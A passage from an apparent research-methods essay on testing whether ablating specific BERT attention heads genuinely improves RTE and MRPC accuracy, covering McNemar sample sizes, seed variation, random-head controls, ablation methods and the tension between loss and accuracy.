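$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.2 + 0.84 \times 0.1997}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}100$$

Testing all 144 heads with a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.00035. This raises the $z$ value for significance to 3.58 and the required sample size to about 7,800 examples.

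| True gain (points) | Discordant examples | Examples needed, one head or layer named in advance | Examples needed, all 144 heads tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1,600 | 3,900 |
| 1 | 4% | 3,100 | 7,800 |
| 1 | 8% | 6,300 | 15,600 |
| 2 | 4% | 780 | 1,950 |
| 3.2 | 10% | 760 | 1,900 |

The official development sets are far too small to detect a one-point gain reliably. If exactly one of the two models is right on 4% of examples, the chance of detecting such a gain is about 13% on RTE and 17% on MRPC. Rotating the parts so that each is used once for testing raises these chances to about 75% and 89%, before allowing for differences between runs. No correction for choosing among 144 heads is necessary, because the choice was made on other examples.

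The discordant share is the least certain input, but a researcher can measure it on the selection part, or in a small pilot, before choosing the sample size. Card and colleagues compared models on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, and found that agreement between models on the development data correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with their agreement on the test data.

The formula applies to the approximate version of McNemar's test. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact version, which gave the earlier p-values for RTE and MRPC, has considerably less power. A compromise called the mid-p test needed at most three more pairs than the approximate version in the cases the paper examined. With thousands of examples, the choice of version probably makes little difference.

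The claimed 3.2-point gain on RTE would be the easiest of the 2019 results to check, because the layer to disable is already known to be the first. If uniform attention in that layer changes 10% of the answers, about 760 examples would be enough to detect a gain of that size.

### How many runs, and what should vary?

More examples can't make up for too few runs. Suppose the effect of disabling a head varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure, since nobody seems to have measured it). Detecting an average effect of one point with 80% power requires a standard error of about 0.36 points, which would take 18 runs even with unlimited examples.

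More runs can't make up for too few examples. If disabling a head fixes the same few examples in every run, more runs won't show how it affects other examples. In that worst case, 100 runs and all 4,076 MRPC examples give a standard error of about 0.35 points, just small enough to detect a one-point effect. The final analysis should resample both runs and examples to account for both sources of error. Even then, the error margins may be slightly too narrow because runs on different splits share many training examples.

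Researchers often handle seeds less carefully than this. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) examined 85 language-processing papers published between 2015 and 2021 and classified 48 as making risky use of seeds. Half of the 48 used a single fixed seed, and the other half compared models using score distributions in which only the seed varied. The real share may be higher, because he searched only for papers containing the phrase "random seed" and thinks that papers without it probably used one fixed seed.

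Bethard recommends treating the seed like any other training setting. A researcher comparing the best models that two methods can produce should try several seeds for each method, keep the model that does best on validation data, and compare the two winners on resampled test sets. A researcher comparing the methods in general should vary all the settings, including the learning rate, because changing only the seed covers a small and biased slice of the possible models. He considers it safe to vary only the seed when measuring how sensitive a method is to the seed.

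The experiment proposed here is mostly a sensitivity analysis, because it measures how much the gain varies across seeds. Bethard seems right that showing that a certain head's removal helps BERT on RTE, however one fine-tunes it, would also require testing different learning rates and training lengths.

His advice to keep the best seed suits this question less well, because a lucky baseline would make disabling a head look worse than it is. Analysing all the runs is safer. If the researcher wants to exclude failed runs, the rule for doing so should be part of the original plan and depend only on the intact model's training loss.

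A fixed seed doesn't guarantee that others can reproduce a run, either. Bethard notes that the same seed can give different results, especially on graphics processors. Card and colleagues recommend releasing fine-tuned checkpoints. That would be particularly useful here because anyone could then disable the same head in the same model.

### Random heads as a control

A gain from disabling the chosen head means more if disabling other heads in the same layer doesn't produce it. For single heads, this control takes almost no extra work, because the researcher only has to disable each of the layer's other 11 heads in turn and score the model on the held-out part. Subtracting their average gain from the chosen head's gain cancels the intact model's score, so a baseline that is low by chance can't affect the comparison.

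An experiment that disables several heads together needs a comparison with disabling random sets of the same size from the same layers, and one random set may not be enough. For example, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tested Pythia 1B, a text-generating model with about a billion weights, on 2,000 sequences. After seeing token A followed by token B, the model had to predict B when A appeared again. It got 4.05% right. Removing a random set of heads, intended as a control, raised this to 36.05%.

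With 2,000 sequences, sampling error can't explain a rise of 32 points. But eight more random sets of heads, drawn in the same way, averaged only 8.02% and ranged from 0.65% to 28.30%, all below the first set's score. Xu looked for particular heads that explained the rise but found no consistent mechanism, and concluded that the result depended mostly on which heads were drawn. Xu recommends at least five draws whenever a control's effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

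The eight later draws still averaged about twice the intact model's score, but they vary so much that the difference, about 1.4 standard errors, could easily be chance. Random removals had much less effect in OLMo 1B, a similar-sized model, where eight draws scored between 0.75% and 1.95%, compared with 1.00% for the intact model. A researcher can't know beforehand how much random removals will affect their model.

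### Two ways to disable, two ways to score

The researcher should disable each chosen head in two ways, by making its attention uniform and by zeroing its output. If only uniform attention helps, the head's attention weights may be harmful while the information it carries is still useful. If only zeroing helps, the head's whole output may be the problem. A third test would reduce the output of every head in the layer by a twelfth. If this produces the same gain as zeroing one head, the problem was probably the strength of the layer's combined output rather than that particular head.

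Accuracy changes only when an answer crosses the model's cutoff, so most changes come from examples that were already close to it. The loss also reflects changes in confidence, so it can get worse while accuracy improves. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.48 and 0.95 to the right answers on two examples, and disabling a head changes these to 0.52 and 0.70. Accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, but the average loss worsens from 0.39 to 0.51. A gain in accuracy is therefore suspect if the loss gets worse.

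A few confident mistakes can dominate the loss. A mask that only makes an overconfident model less confident will therefore lower the loss without improving any answers. Before comparing the models, the researcher should refit each model's threshold and overall confidence on the selection part.

Xu reports loss as well as accuracy for a small model that had learned to retrieve a code word from a story. Removing four control heads left accuracy on this task at about 85%, but raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 1.80. Removing the four heads that the task depended on raised that loss only slightly more, to 1.82. Accuracy on the retrieval task alone would have made the control heads look useless.

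### Reading the results

The table shows what each explanation predicts on the held-out examples, after refitting the thresholds:

| Explanation | Head chosen for one run, tested in that run | Head chosen over five runs, tested in new runs | Other heads in the same layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable harmful head | Gain, if the search finds the head | Gain | Little or no gain |
| Quirk of one checkpoint | Gain | No gain on average | Little or no gain |
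| Noise | No gain on average | No gain on average | No gain on average |
| A problem the whole layer shares, such as too strong an output | Gain | Gain | Similar gain |

Results are likely to be mixed. Disabling a head might add two points in the run used to choose it but only half a point in new runs, which would suggest a small stable effect plus a larger one specific to the original run. If run-specific effects turn out to be large, disabling a head could still help someone with enough labelled examples to search their own checkpoint, but a published list of heads to disable would be of little use.

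The same data could be used to test the 2019 finding that disabling a random head improves performance on average on MRPC and RTE. This only requires averaging the held-out gains from disabling each of the 144 heads over the 100 runs, without selecting any heads.

A negative result could also be wrong. On MRPC, with the spread between runs assumed above, the experiment would miss a real one-point gain about one time in five even if the search always picked the right head, and more often if it didn't.
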